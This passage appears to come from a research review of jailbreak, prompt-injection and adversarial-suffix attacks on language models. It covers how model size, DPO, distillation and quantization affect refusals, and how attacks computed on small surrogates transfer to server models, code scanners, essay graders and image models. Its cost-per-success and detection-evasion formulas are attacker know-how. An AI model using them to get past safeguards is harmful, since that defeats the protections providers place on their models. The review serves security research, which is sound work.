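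Translating questions can also make a small model look safer than it is. StableLM-2 Chat answered 75.7% of the questions in English, 2.9% in Bengali and none in Swahili. It officially supports only English, so it probably could not write a coherent answer in the other two. Larger models, by contrast, are often vulnerable in languages with little training data, because they understand the question but their safety training covered mostly other languages.

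This may also explain why Gemma 3 270M, one of the smallest of the 59 small models, has the lowest average, 20.1%. It refused most plain requests, so it has some safety training. But AutoDAN and SimpleAdaptive never succeeded on it, and a model of that size may be unable to follow their long prompts.

MMLU scores fit this account. Models with higher scores answered fewer plain harmful requests (a correlation of −0.71, the strongest in the study) but were easier to attack with SimpleAdaptive and Crescendo. A more capable model can recognise more harmful questions and also follow more of an attacker's instructions.

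Two versions of Microsoft's Phi-3-mini are the same size, but one can process about 4,000 tokens at a time and the other 128,000. AutoDAN succeeded on 17.1% of questions against the first and 32.9% against the second, while GCG, which adds only a short suffix, succeeded slightly less often against the second. Being able to read longer prompts seems to have made the model more vulnerable to attacks that depend on them, although Microsoft's extra training for long texts could also have changed how it refuses.

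Weak models also distort the results in the opposite direction, because some of their harmful answers are of little use but the standard success rate counts them the same as a complete set of instructions. Wang and colleagues measured the share of repeated three-word sequences in the answers their judge had counted as successful. The share exceeded 40% in most of the weaker families and reached 80% for Dolly, an early open chat model, but was below 5% for the two larger models. One TinyLlama model repeated the same generic phrase without the details an attacker would want.

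Low capability can make a small model look safer than its refusals justify, and can also make its failures look more dangerous than they are. These two errors do not reliably cancel out, because the first depends on the attack and the second depends on what the model writes when the attack works.

### Counting only what the model first got right

Howe and colleagues dealt with part of this problem by excluding from the denominator every example that a model got wrong before the attack. An attack on a classifier succeeded if it turned a correct answer into a wrong one, and an attack on a chatbot succeeded if it got an answer to a question that the model had refused when asked plainly.

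In an invented example, a small and a large version of an assistant that must refuse dessert questions each receive 100 requests. Every request that a model answers when asked plainly also succeeds under attack.

| | Small assistant | Large assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Answers when asked plainly | 44 | 2 |
| Refusals | 56 | 98 |
| Refusals that the attack overturns | 28 | 49 |
| Success rate over all requests | 72% | 51% |
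| Success rate over refused requests | 50% | 50% |

The small assistant is much easier to attack by the usual measure, but by the second measure the two are equally robust, and the small one only refuses less often to begin with. These refusal rates are realistic. The smallest Qwen2.5 chat model that Howe and colleagues tested refused 55.6% of harmful questions before any attack, and the largest refused 98.1%.

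The second measure has its own drawback. A weak model may refuse only the most obviously harmful questions, which are also the ones it would refuse most firmly. The small and large models are then tested on different sets of questions, and the small model's set may be easier to keep refusing under attack.

### Changing size while keeping more of the training the same

Howe and colleagues ran most of their experiments on Pythia, a family of open models. Pythia's developers trained every size on the same 300 billion tokens, so the researchers could vary size without the usual changes in training data. They turned Pythia models with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters into classifiers for six tasks, including spotting spam, judging whether a film review was positive, and deciding which of two words was longer. For four of the tasks, they also used Qwen2.5 models of up to 14 billion parameters.

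None of these classifiers had any safety training, and larger ones were not reliably more robust. On film reviews, GCG fooled the smallest Pythia model almost every time and the largest less than 20% of the time. On spam, however, it succeeded more often against the model with 6.7 billion parameters than against the one with 124 million. On word length, size made no visible difference. Among the Qwen2.5 classifiers, larger models were somewhat more robust on film reviews but not on spam.

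In the only task with a steady trend, GCG succeeded less often with each increase in the size of Qwen2.5 chat models, which do have safety training. The researchers think larger models learn more from safety training, but they did not compare these models with chat models that lacked it, so the experiment does not isolate the cause.

The trend also conflicts with the other two studies, which ran GCG on members of the same family. Yi and colleagues found a success rate of 80% at all three sizes they tested, and Wang and colleagues found 55.7% at 0.5 billion parameters and 54.3% at 3 billion. The conflict may come from the range of sizes, since Howe and colleagues tested models of up to 14 billion parameters, or from the different denominators used to calculate success rates. It may also come from the strength of the attacks. If a search is strong enough to defeat nearly every model it can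 defeat, success rates will be similar at all sizes, even if some models were harder to break. Howe and colleagues varied the strength of their attacks between tasks to keep the rates away from 0% and 100%.

### How much computing an attack needs

A single success rate is a measurement at one level of effort. Howe and colleagues therefore measured how success grew as the attacker spent more computing power, and found a smooth relationship across sizes and attacks. If p is the success rate and C the computation spent on the attack, the results roughly follow a straight line on a particular scale:

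log₁₀(p / (1 − p)) = a × log₁₀(C) + b

The fraction p / (1 − p) is the odds of success. The number b sets the starting level, and the slope, a, sets how fast the odds improve with computation. Doubling the computation multiplies the odds by 2ᵃ. If a is 0.5, quadrupling the computation doubles the odds, which raises the success rate from 10% to 18%, from 50% to 67%, or from 90% to 95%. More computation always raises the success rate, but the last few cases take much more of it.

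Attacks on larger Pythia models took more search steps to reach a given success rate, while attacks on Qwen2.5 models took about the same number across sizes. In both families, larger models still took more compute to attack because each step used more.

To compare model sizes, the researchers also measured the attack's computation as a fraction of the computation used to train the model. Attacking larger models still usually took a larger fraction, and extra computation often helped the attacker less. One exception was BEAST, an attack that builds a suffix one token at a time without gradients. Against spam classifiers, it gained more from extra computation on the larger Pythia models.

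### Training models on the attacks

In adversarial training, developers attack a model, add the altered inputs to its training data with the correct answers, train it further, and repeat this with the improved model. Howe and colleagues added 200 attacked examples in each round and trained on 1,000 examples, some attacked and some unaltered.

This worked at every model size. On several tasks, GCG's success rate fell from above 90% to below 20% in five rounds, and further rounds brought it below 5%. Accuracy on ordinary inputs usually stayed the same or improved.

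Large models needed fewer rounds of training to reach a given level of robustness, but more computation in total because each round required more. A developer of a small model would therefore have to produce more attacked examples but could reach the same robustness with less computation. Large and small models improved at similar rates, so large models that began with an advantage kept it, but the gap did not widen.

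The difference was greater when the attack changed after training. The models had been trained only on adversarial suffixes, and the researchers then tested them with the adversarial tokens placed 90% of the way through the text. Large models kept most of their new robustness, while small ones improved more slowly or stopped improving. When the tokens came at the start of the text, the training did not reliably protect models of any size. In one test, the researchers trained models on random suffixes and then attacked them with GCG. Small models gained more robustness than large ones in that test, but the attack's success rate against the small models only fell from above 95% to below 75%.

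The researchers also calculated how much more computation an attacker needs to maintain a 2% success rate when the defender doubles the computation used for adversarial training. For every model size they studied, the attacker could do this by less than doubling its own computation, which favours the attacker. This advantage was greatest for the smallest models and shrank as models grew. The researchers suggest that the advantage could eventually shift to the defender for sufficiently large models, but this is an extrapolation from classifiers.

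### What later training does to refusals

If size explains little about how easily a model is attacked, the steps that turn a trained model into a chatbot may explain more. Some developers publish versions of a model from before and after one of these steps, so researchers can compare the two. These comparisons are stronger evidence than a correlation across model families, although a single step can involve more than one change.

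One such step is direct preference optimization (DPO). Developers show the model pairs of answers to the same question, one preferred and one rejected, and adjust its weights to make the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. DPO often follows supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from written examples. Wang and colleagues compared models that had only undergone supervised fine-tuning with versions that had also undergone DPO.

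| Model | Plain request: fine-tuning only | Plain request: with DPO | Average of 12 methods: fine-tuning only | Average of 12 methods: with DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCPM-2B | 18.6% | 45.7% | 41.7% | 60.5% |
| H2O-Danube-1.8B | 61.4% | 60.0% | 53.3% | 62.7% |
| H2O-Danube2-1.8B | 41.4% | 51.4% | 55.7% | 62.7% |

The average rose in all three pairs. MiniCPM changed most, with GCG's success rate on it rising from 12.9% to 50.0%. The effect on plain requests was less consistent. It barely changed the first Danube model, which already answered most of them.

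The versions trained with DPO often began with a refusal and then answered anyway. Wang and colleagues suggest that the preference data favored helpful answers and included too few cases where the better answer was a refusal, which would unintentionally make refusals less likely. They did not test this by changing the data.

DPO can't be harmful in every case, though. The developers of Phi-4-mini and Llama 3.2 also used it, and the average attack success rates were 27.5% on Phi-4-mini and 29.1% on Llama 3.2 1B, among the lowest in the study. This fits the explanation that the examples matter more than the method, but these models differ from MiniCPM and Danube in many other ways.

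Distillation, in which a student model learns from a larger teacher's outputs, gives clearer evidence about the effect of safety examples. DeepSeek trained several smaller models on reasoning written by its large model R1. Wang and colleagues found that the resulting 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model answered 27.1% of plain harmful requests and the 7-billion-parameter one answered 51.4%. The models nearly always began their reasoning by treating the harmful question as an ordinary problem to solve. The researchers think the likely cause is a lack of safety examples in R1's outputs.

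They then tested two other models with 1.5 billion parameters, STAR1 and RealSafe, whose developers had used the same family of teachers but included reasoning about safety. Attacks succeeded on average 6.7% and 1.6% of the time, against 28.9% for the DeepSeek version. A student of this size can therefore learn to refuse harmful requests very well. The comparison is not perfectly controlled, since the developers of the safer models may have changed other details. The low rates also don't show whether the models refuse harmless questions, which would make them less useful.

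Distillation weakened safety mainly against plain requests. The DeepSeek model with 1.5 billion parameters had an average attack success rate of 28.9% across all methods, one of the lowest in the study. Yi and colleagues found a similar pattern in the 8-billion-parameter Llama model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's outputs. It answered 47.4% of plain requests, compared with 5.9% for Llama 3 8B. The average success rate for jailbreaks rose less, from 21.0% to 31.3%, and AutoDAN worked slightly less often on the distilled version.

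### Compression and the amount of training data

Phones usually run compressed models, so a test of the original weights might miss damage that compression has done to a model's refusals. Both studies of small chat models looked for such damage from quantization, which stores weights in fewer bits, and neither found any. Yi and colleagues compared Qwen2.5 1.5B with three quantized versions, which were not clearly easier to attack and were sometimes slightly harder.

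Wang and colleagues tested the same three kinds of quantization on the wider Qwen2.5 series and also saw small improvements. The largest, a 15.9% reduction in attack success, came from AWQ, which takes the model's activations into account when compressing its weights. They propose that compression removes some of the noisy internal signals that attacks exploit. But the benefit was greatest against gradient-based attacks, so gradients may simply guide the search for attack prompts less well in a quantized model, without any improvement in the model's refusals. Testing the compressed model with attack prompts developed on the uncompressed one would help distinguish these explanations.

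Both results come from one model family, and not all research agrees with them, including *Increased LLM Vulnerabilities from Fine-tuning and Quantization* (Kumar and colleagues, 2024), which Wang and colleagues cite. Wang and colleagues also ran four small models in a 4-bit format on an Android phone and typed in harmful requests by hand, and the models still gave harmful answers. This was a spot check without success rates, but it gives no reason to think that running a model on a phone makes it safer.

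ProSparse also saves computation, by training a model so that many of its internal activations are exactly zero and the device can skip the corresponding calculations. Attacks succeeded against the sparse version of MiniCPM-1B 37.6% of the time on average, compared with 43.8% for the ordinary version. On plain requests, the two versions differed by one question out of 70. Two of the 12 attack methods account for about two-thirds of the overall reduction, and a few others worked slightly better on the sparse model. Such uneven results from one pair of models are weak evidence that sparsity is a defence.

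There is even less evidence that parameter sharing, in which several parts of a model use the same weights, makes models easier to attack. Yi and colleagues suggest that it may have weakened MobiLlama by changing the proportion of weights that matter for safety. This is a guess, because they had no version of MobiLlama without parameter sharing to compare it with.

The evidence on the amount of training data is only correlational. Models trained on more text answered fewer plain harmful requests, but they were no better at resisting Crescendo or SimpleAdaptive. More text may help a model recognise a harmful question, or the developers who could afford the most data may also have spent more on safety training.

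The amount of text a model was trained on is only loosely related to how well it resists attack. TinyLlama and Phi-3-mini were each trained on about 3 trillion tokens, yet the latest TinyLlama answered 71.4% of plain harmful requests and the 4,000-token version of Phi-3-mini answered 14.3%. Llama 3.2 3B was trained on up to 9 trillion tokens, but attacks on it still had a higher average success rate than attacks on that version of Phi-3-mini, 39.3% against 33.0%. Wang and colleagues suspect that Microsoft's careful selection of textbook-like data helped Phi-3-mini, but they note that the models also differ in design and safety training. They also cite a controlled study, *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* by Li, Chen and colleagues, which gives better evidence that the content of training data matters. By their account, changing the proportion of safety-related text in the original training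 data changed how well the same model resisted jailbreaks.

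## How well attacks computed on small language models work on larger ones

Attacks computed on one language model sometimes work on another, but in the few published tests with small surrogates, they rarely worked on recent server models. In the closest test, *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) computed prompt injections on a model with 4 billion parameters, and fewer than 2% worked on GPT-5. Most of the higher published success rates come from surrogates with 7 to 14 billion parameters, which are larger than the models most phones run, or from older targets such as GPT-3.5. The rates also depend on what researchers count as a success.

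### What a raw success rate includes

Suppose researchers compute a suffix on a small model, add it to 200 dessert requests and send them to a larger assistant that is supposed to refuse such requests. To judge the replies, they use a rule that counts any reply without a refusal phrase as a success. By this rule, 40 of the attempts succeed, or 20%. The table shows how this made-up success rate falls as the researchers add controls.

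| What the researchers count | Successes | Requests | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies without a refusal phrase | 40 | 200 | 20.0% |
| The same, but only for requests the assistant refuses without a suffix | 24 | 184 | 13.0% |
| The same, but only if the reply contains a usable recipe | 14 | 184 | 7.6% |
| The same, minus the successes of a random suffix | 14 − 8 = 6 | 184 | 3.3 points |

The assistant answers 16 of the requests with no suffix, so the researchers exclude them. In 10 of the other 24 successes, it agrees to help but never gives a recipe. The attack therefore gets recipes for 14 of the remaining 184 requests (7.6%). A random suffix of the same length gets them for 8 (4.3%), perhaps because any odd string at the end of a prompt slightly disrupts the assistant's behavior. Only the difference of 3.3 points is due to the search on the small model. With so few requests, that difference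 has a margin of error of about 5 points, so the true effect may be zero.

Published studies apply these controls unevenly. One experiment in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2025) uses only prompts that fail without a suffix. *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal* (Meade, Patel and Reddy, 2024) keeps every request and subtracts the success rate without the suffix from the rate with it. It sets negative differences to zero, so a suffix that makes a model refuse more often counts as having no effect, which can raise its averages slightly.

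The choice of judge can matter as much as the baseline. *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) found that a rule based on how the reply begins greatly overestimated GCG's success compared with judgments by GPT-4o. Meade and colleagues replaced such a rule with the judge model Llama-Guard. They did not check whether the harmful replies were relevant or helpful, so even their stricter count may include replies that are useless to an attacker.

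Random strings are a less common control. *Syntax- and Compilation-Preserving Evasion of LLM Vulnerability Detectors* (Sun, Oprea and Wong, 2026) used one in testing language models that scan code for security flaws. Random tokens in a comment made the scanner miss 13.2% of the flaws it had previously caught, against 91.5% for a string found by GCG. Most of the GCG string's effect clearly came from the search, but a transfer rate of 15% reported without this control would be hard to interpret, because random tokens might have done almost as well.

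Models' replies are also partly random, so a request that fails once may succeed on another try. If a plain request has a 5% chance of getting an answer on each try, it has a 34% chance of getting at least one in eight tries. Researchers should sample several replies both with and without the suffix, and count them by the same rule.

Providers can also change server models without renaming them. Meade and colleagues put their results for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in an appendix, partly because OpenAI might have patched the models against such suffixes without announcing it. They also couldn't know which filters and hidden instructions were used with the models. Unless researchers record the target's version and the date, nobody can tell whether a later failure to repeat the result is due to a mistake or an update.

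### The first results and the attempt to generalise them

Zou and colleagues made the idea of transfer between chat models well known. They computed suffixes on the open Vicuna models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, and in one run also on Guanaco, another open family, at the same sizes. They then tried the suffixes with 388 new harmful requests on the March 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

| What they sent | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM-2 |
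|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 1.8% | 8.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Plain request, asking for a reply that begins with agreement | 5.7% | 13.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Better of two suffixes from Vicuna | 34.3% | 34.5% | 2.6% | 0.0% | 31.7% |
| One suffix from Vicuna and Guanaco | 47.4% | 29.1% | 37.6% | 1.8% | 36.1% |
| Any of four suffixes | 86.6% | 46.9% | 47.9% | 2.1% | 66.0% |

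These models refused nearly all the plain requests (first row), so most of the success in the lower rows is a gain over that baseline. The table has no row for random suffixes, but a random suffix probably wouldn't raise success by 30 or 40 points.

The best-known figures come from the last row, where a request counts as a success if any of four suffixes works. The fourth suffix was the other three joined together. A single suffix was much less effective, raising GPT-4's success rate by at most 26.5 percentage points over the plain request. Nearly all the attacks failed on Claude 2. PaLM-2's replies varied, so the researchers checked eight replies and counted a success if any complied.

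Attacks transferred more easily to larger models of the same family. Suffixes computed only on the 7-billion-parameter Vicuna nearly always worked on larger Vicuna models. This would suit an attacker with a small surrogate, but Vicuna models have weak defences. Meade and colleagues class them among the models that had supervised fine-tuning but no preference training.

Meade and colleagues tested whether such results hold more widely, using 13 open models. They repeated three of the surrogate combinations from the earlier work and computed three suffixes for each. They measured the gain over the plain request on the same 25 requests they had used to find the suffixes, which should make success easier than on new requests. Some suffixes transferred to Guanaco 7B and MPT-7B-Chat. The average gain was zero on Gemma 7B, Llama 2 7B and one version of Starling 7B, all of which had undergone preference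 training.

They then used the six preference-trained models as surrogates, singly and in pairs. One was Gemma 2B, which is small enough to run on a phone. None of the nine combinations produced suffixes that worked consistently on other models. A suffix worked on Llama 2 7B or Llama 2 13B only if the search had included that same model, so even suffixes computed on one of the two failed on the other.

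Many of these searches had already failed on the surrogate. Suffixes computed on Llama 2 13B raised the attack success rate on that model by an average of only 4 points, and two of the three got no harmful answers from it. A suffix that fails on the model it was computed on is a poor test of transfer. The results show that an attacker who runs GCG for up to 24 hours on such a model will usually have no working suffix to transfer. They are weaker evidence about how well a working suffix would transfer, and Meade and colleagues do not claim that transferable suffixes don't exist.

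The two studies are consistent. Meade and colleagues reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5 and found little transfer to GPT-4. The studies differ mainly in their targets, as the earlier one included few open models with preference training. Meade and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama 2 on a few hundred safety examples. The resulting model answered only 2.1% of plain harmful requests, which made it look nearly as safe as the preference-trained models, but suffixes computed on other models often worked on it. A low rate of answering plain requests is therefore weak evidence that a target will resist transfer.

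### Two sets of results from 2025

Downey-Webb, Jogunola and Ajao (2025), in *Safeguarding Efficacy in Large Language Models*, report that GCG prompts computed on Llama-2-7B-Chat transferred to GPT-4 17.0% of the time. Llama-2-7B-Chat is above the size limit for a small model. They also attacked Phi-2, a 2.7-billion-parameter model from Microsoft, but did not use it as a surrogate. They tested each attack with 200 harmful questions and used GPT-4 as the judge. The second attack in the table, Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP), needs no gradients. One language model writes prompts, another scores the replies, and the search continues from the most promising attempts.

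| Target | GCG | TAP |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, the surrogate | 9.0% | 3.0% |
| Phi-2 | 7.5% | 9.5% |
| GPT-3.5 | 15.5% | 7.5% |
| GPT-4 | 17.0% | 9.5% |

The GCG prompts worked more often on the server models than on the model they were computed on. Downey-Webb and colleagues conclude that such prompts exploit weaknesses shared across models. They may be right, but they report no success rate for the same questions without a suffix. GPT-4 may have answered some of those questions anyway, since an early version answered 8.0% of the plain requests that Zou and colleagues sent it. If the rate here was similar, the suffixes added about 9 percentage points.

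Another table in the paper gives GCG's success on GPT-3.5 as 0.5%, not 15.5%, and the paper does not explain the difference. The judge was GPT-4, so it rated its own replies when GPT-4 was the target. It agreed with people on 90% to 100% of replies to GCG prompts, depending on the target. For TAP prompts, however, agreement was only 20% on GPT-3.5 and 40% on GPT-4, so the TAP rates for those two models are unreliable.

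Biswas and colleagues used a stricter count, requiring two separate judge models to agree that a reply was harmful. They took 50 requests from each of four collections and computed suffixes on the 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and Vicuna. The suffixes from Llama 2 succeeded 21.0% of the time on GPT-3.5, and those from Vicuna 20.0%. They also tried newer server models, GPT-4o-mini and several versions of Claude, and reported limited success.

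Biswas and colleagues' results on open models show how much a transfer rate depends on the target. Suffixes computed on Llama 2 worked only 20.5% of the time on Llama 2 itself but 47.0% of the time on Mistral 7B. Suffixes from Vicuna worked on Mistral 49.0% of the time, and an attack computed directly on Mistral worked 60.0% of the time. Mistral is probably easy to break, since two unrelated surrogates did nearly as well as its own gradients. Biswas and colleagues do not report how many of the requests Mistral answered without a suffix, so part of the 47.0% may not be due to the attack.

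*Beyond Suffixes* (2026) reports a similar pattern. GCG suffixes computed on each of five models succeeded against one target 52% to 97% of the time. Against another target, suffixes from four of the five models never succeeded.

### A small surrogate against recent server models

The test by Hofer and colleagues comes closest to testing the claim about small models, because its surrogate, Qwen3-4B, is small enough to run on a phone and its targets include server models released in 2025. It concerns prompt injection, not jailbreaks. It uses AgentDojo, a set of simulated workplaces in which a language model acts as an assistant with tools for email, banking, travel and team chat. The injected text, placed for example in a calendar entry, is an instruction to do something the user never requested.

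AgentDojo checks whether the assistant took the attacker's action, such as sending an email. No judge model has to interpret a reply, and the attack fails if the assistant promises to send the email but doesn't. The assistant is also very unlikely to take the attacker's action by coincidence. But the hidden text contains the attacker's instruction in plain words, and some targets might follow it without any help from the search. The plain instruction alone is therefore a fair baseline, like the plain request in a jailbreak test.

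The researchers computed some injections for one known task and others to work across many tasks. On Qwen3-32B, the single-task injections succeeded 24.7% of the time and the multi-task injections 36.0%. The rate fell to 7.7% on Gemini 2.5 Flash and below 2% on GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Qwen3-32B has eight times as many parameters as the surrogate, so a difference in size alone does not prevent transfer. But it belongs to the same family, and the researchers ran it without a provider's defences. The server models differ from the surrogate in developer, training, size and surrounding filters, and the experiment cannot show which of these differences explain their resistance. The cause may not matter to an attacker, but it matters to anyone trying to predict whether the next server model will also resist.

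Injections written to work across many tasks transferred better to Qwen3-32B than injections written for a single task. This fits the overfitting that Zou and colleagues saw in long searches, since an injection that has to work in many situations can rely less on the peculiarities of one. Searching across tasks did not help enough for the injections to transfer to GPT-5.

When Hofer and colleagues ran TAP on GPT-5 itself, using its responses to improve the injections, about 5% of attempts succeeded, which is low but still better than transfer from Qwen3-4B. On Qwen3-4B, TAP succeeded 45.2% of the time and GCG 24.1%, even though GCG had access to the model's weights. The researchers attribute GCG's poor result to unstable searches when it is run with a reasonable amount of compute. A small model's gradients may therefore be less useful to an attacker than a capable language model that can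 write and revise prompts.

### Changing only the size

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of the surrogate's size. To do that, researchers would need to compute the same attack on several sizes of one model family and test the results on one target. No published jailbreak study appears to have done this.

Sun and colleagues come closest to testing this, with attacks on code scanners. The attacker adds a string to a program, without changing what the program does, so that the scanner labels flawed code as safe. They counted only flaws that the scanner caught before the attack. Strings computed on a 0.5-billion-parameter surrogate succeeded against a 32-billion-parameter scanner 6.87% of the time, and strings computed on a 1.5-billion-parameter surrogate succeeded 6.42% of the time. The rate was 26.94% with a 14-billion-parameter surrogate and 92.60% when the researchers attacked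 the scanner directly.

Attacks computed on either small surrogate succeeded about a quarter as often as those computed on the 14-billion-parameter one. Both rates are also below the 13.2% that random tokens achieved elsewhere in the same paper. The random tokens may have faced an easier scanner, so the comparison is only suggestive, but it is unclear whether the searches on the two small models helped at all.

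The result needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it. In the paper's tests of direct attacks on other scanners, the success rate varied by up to about 11 points depending on the examples used in the search. That variation is large compared with a success rate of 6% or 7%, though chance is less likely to explain a difference of 20 points. The effect of surrogate size may also differ between scanners and chatbots, because a scanner chooses between two labels, while a jailbreak has to get a chatbot to write a useful answer.

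The paper's summary is more alarming. It describes strings from "small" surrogates, here meaning 14 billion parameters, as transferring effectively to closed models. With that surrogate, the attack hid 87.0% of the flaws that GPT-4o had caught and 44.0% of those that GPT-5-mini had caught, counting a flaw as hidden if any of five versions of the attack worked. By that count, the same surrogate also reached 99.4% on the 32-billion-parameter scanner, so the 26.94% is probably the rate for just one version. An attacker can try all five only if the scanner lets the same code be resubmitted enough times.

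*Fooling LLM graders into giving better grades* (Yamamura and Ganguli, 2024) varied the size of the target instead. The study computed a suffix on Llama 3.1 8B that led the model to give school essays higher marks. The suffix also raised marks on Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen2.5 72B and two Gemini 1.5 models, on essay questions and instructions it had not been computed for. The study measured success as the gain in marks over the same essay without the suffix.

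The suffix tended to raise marks less on the larger model in each of three pairs: Llama 3.1 70B and 405B, Qwen2.5 7B and 72B, and Gemini 1.5 Flash and Pro. On essays with low marks, it sometimes had no effect or lowered the mark further. The researchers suspect that larger models process the text differently from the 8-billion-parameter surrogate, but they lacked the resources to compute a suffix on a large model for comparison. It therefore remains possible that larger models are harder to fool with any suffix.

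These results also show why a transfer rate measured on one task cannot be assumed to hold for another. An attack that makes a model give a higher grade or miss a flaw in code does not have to overcome safety training, as a jailbreak does. Such attacks may therefore transfer more easily than a jailbreak to the same model, and a provider's work on refusals may do little to prevent this.

### Why the results for pictures seem to conflict

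Attackers can also use pictures against models that accept them, but the two main studies of whether these attacks transfer seem to have conflicting results. *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (2024) tested more than 40 models that read both pictures and text. It searched for pictures that would make one model comply with harmful requests in general, then tried them on other models and found very little transfer, despite considerable effort.

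The exceptions involved closely related models. Some pictures partly worked when two models had started from identical weights and one had then been trained further or on additional data. But attacks failed to transfer between otherwise closely related models when one had learned to connect pictures with text in one stage and the other in two. The researchers conclude that the way a model passes visual information to its language part is critical to whether an attack transfers.

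In September 2026, Nie, Zhang and colleagues reported in *One Attack to Fool Them All* that their attack succeeded on 77.1% of pictures, averaged over ten commercial models. The rate was 77.2% on GPT-5.4, 81.6% on Claude 4.6 and 80.9% on Gemini 3.1. Their surrogates were three versions of CLIP, a model that learns to match pictures with captions and cannot hold a conversation.

The two studies measured different things. In the second, the attacker slightly altered one picture so that a model would mistake it for another, such as a market scene. A judge model scored how similar the target's description of the altered picture was to its description of the intended one, with 0.5 out of 1 as the threshold for success. A successful attack made the target misdescribe a picture, not do something it would normally refuse to do.

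The threshold does not seem to let many chance matches through. An earlier attack that Nie and colleagues ran for comparison scored only 0.6% on the same ten models, and chance matches would have raised that figure too. When the researchers halved the largest change allowed to any pixel, the success rate on six of the models fell from 81.4% to 47.7%.

Nie and colleagues also tested image moderation by asking models whether pictures contained violence, sexual content, illegal activity or shocking material. The attack cut the share of unsafe pictures that GPT-5.5 detected from 76.3% to 9.1%, and the share that Claude Opus 4.8 detected from 65.7% to 1.0%. More reasoning did not reliably reduce the attack's success, and in one test it raised the success rate on GPT-5.5 from 64% to 70%.

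So an attacker can use freely available surrogates to make a leading model misread a picture, but this does not show that a picture can make the model obey a harmful request. The first study looked for pictures that would do this and found almost none that transferred. Neither study used a small language model as the surrogate for a text attack, and the high success rate for pictures is not evidence that suffixes transfer well. Transfer seems easier when the attack only has to change what the target perceives or how it rates something, as the results for the essay grader and the code scanner also suggest.

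### Cost per success

A low transfer rate need not deter an attacker whose searches are cheap. The simplest measure of this trade-off is:

cost per success = cost of one search / transfer rate

If searching for an attack on a 1-billion-parameter model takes a seventieth of the compute needed on a 70-billion-parameter model, the small model is the more efficient surrogate unless its transfer rate is less than a seventieth of the large model's. For example, a 0.5% transfer rate from the small model would yield as many successful attacks per unit of compute as a 35% rate from the large one.

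The next table applies the formula to the rates from Sun and colleagues, assuming that all searches are equally long and use compute in proportion to model size. One unit is the compute used by a search on the 14-billion-parameter surrogate.

| Model used for the search | Cost of the search | Success on the 32-billion scanner | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters | 0.04 | 6.87% | 0.52 |
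| 1.5 billion parameters | 0.11 | 6.42% | 1.67 |
| 14 billion parameters | 1.00 | 26.94% | 3.71 |
| The scanner itself, 32 billion | 2.29 | 92.60% | 2.47 |

By this measure, the smallest surrogate is about seven times as good as the 14-billion-parameter one, despite its much lower transfer rate. But the ratio is misleading here because Sun and colleagues computed each string once and used it on every program. As the number of programs grows, the search computation per program approaches zero, while the smallest surrogate's success rate stays low. Reducing the search computation matters most when every request needs a new suffix.

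The ratio is also accurate only if every search produces a suffix worth sending. Meade and colleagues often got no harmful answers from a preference-trained model after searching on it for 24 hours. The attacker can discard these failures in private, but they still increase the computing time needed for each usable suffix, especially if the surrogate has strong safety training.

Treating attempts as independent causes a larger error. A transfer rate of 10% could mean that each new suffix has a 10% chance of working on any request, in which case trying ten suffixes would give a 65% chance of success. It could also mean that the same one in ten requests always succeeds and the rest never do, in which case trying more suffixes would not help.

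The results of Zou and colleagues lie between these extremes. On GPT-4, three of their suffixes had success rates of 34.5%, 29.1% and 24.2%, the last for a suffix made by joining the others together. If successes had been independent, at least one of these three would have worked on about 65% of requests. Even with a fourth suffix included, at least one of the four worked on only 46.9%. None of them worked on the remaining requests, and an attacker who planned by the simple ratio would have badly underestimated how many attempts those would take.

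Failures on a server model can also cost the attacker access. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the provider notices each failed attempt with probability d and closes the account. The chance of succeeding before that happens is:

p / (p + (1 − p) × d)

If the provider notices 5% of failures, an attacker with a transfer rate of 20% has an 83% chance of succeeding before being noticed. With a transfer rate of 2%, the chance falls to 29%. The formula still treats attempts as independent, so it overstates the attacker's chances when some requests never succeed. The rates are invented, and providers' real detection rates may be very different. GCG's suffixes probably make detection more likely, since meaningless strings stand out, and Meade and colleagues cite several proposals for filtering prompts on that basis.

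Searches that take little compute don't reduce the number of visible failures, because a suffix's success on the surrogate doesn't reliably predict whether it will transfer. Testing suffixes on other open models first may help, but only if those models fail in the same way as the target.

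## Why an attack on one model can work on another

An attack that works on one model is more likely to work on another if the two models process text in similar ways and the attack is strong on the first. The best evidence comes from open language models, because researchers can examine the internals of both the surrogate and the target. This evidence is stronger for pairs of large models than for a small model paired with a large one. Some evidence, mostly from image classifiers, also suggests that models that are hard to attack make better surrogates.

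### Aligned gradients and shared features

Researchers first studied transfer in image classifiers. Ball, Hasrati and colleagues review their explanations in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*. Tramèr and colleagues (2017) identified conditions on the data under which attacks transfer between linear and quadratic models. Demontis and colleagues (2019) pointed to the complexity of the models and the similarity of their gradients.

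A short calculation shows why gradients matter. An attacker who wants a classifier to mislabel an image tries to raise its loss on the correct label. Let g_S be the gradient of the surrogate's loss with respect to the image and g_T the gradient of the target's. If the attacker moves the image a small distance ε in the direction of g_S, the target's loss changes by about:

change in the target's loss ≈ ε × |g_T| × cos(angle between g_S and g_T)

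The length |g_T| measures how sensitive the target is to the worst small change. The cosine is the fraction of that worst-case effect that the surrogate's attack achieves. Suppose an image has two pixels, the surrogate's gradient is (3, 4), and the target's is (4, 3). Both have length 5, and the cosine is (3 × 4 + 4 × 3) / 25 = 0.96, so the attack is 96% as effective as one computed on the target itself. If the target's gradient were (4, −3), the target would be just as sensitive, but the cosine would be zero and a small step computed on the surrogate would have almost no effect.

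The formula does not include model size, so a small model can in principle be a good surrogate for a large one. But the formula holds only for small changes, and swapping a token is a large change, so it is less reliable for text. Hong and colleagues have still compared input gradients between language models.

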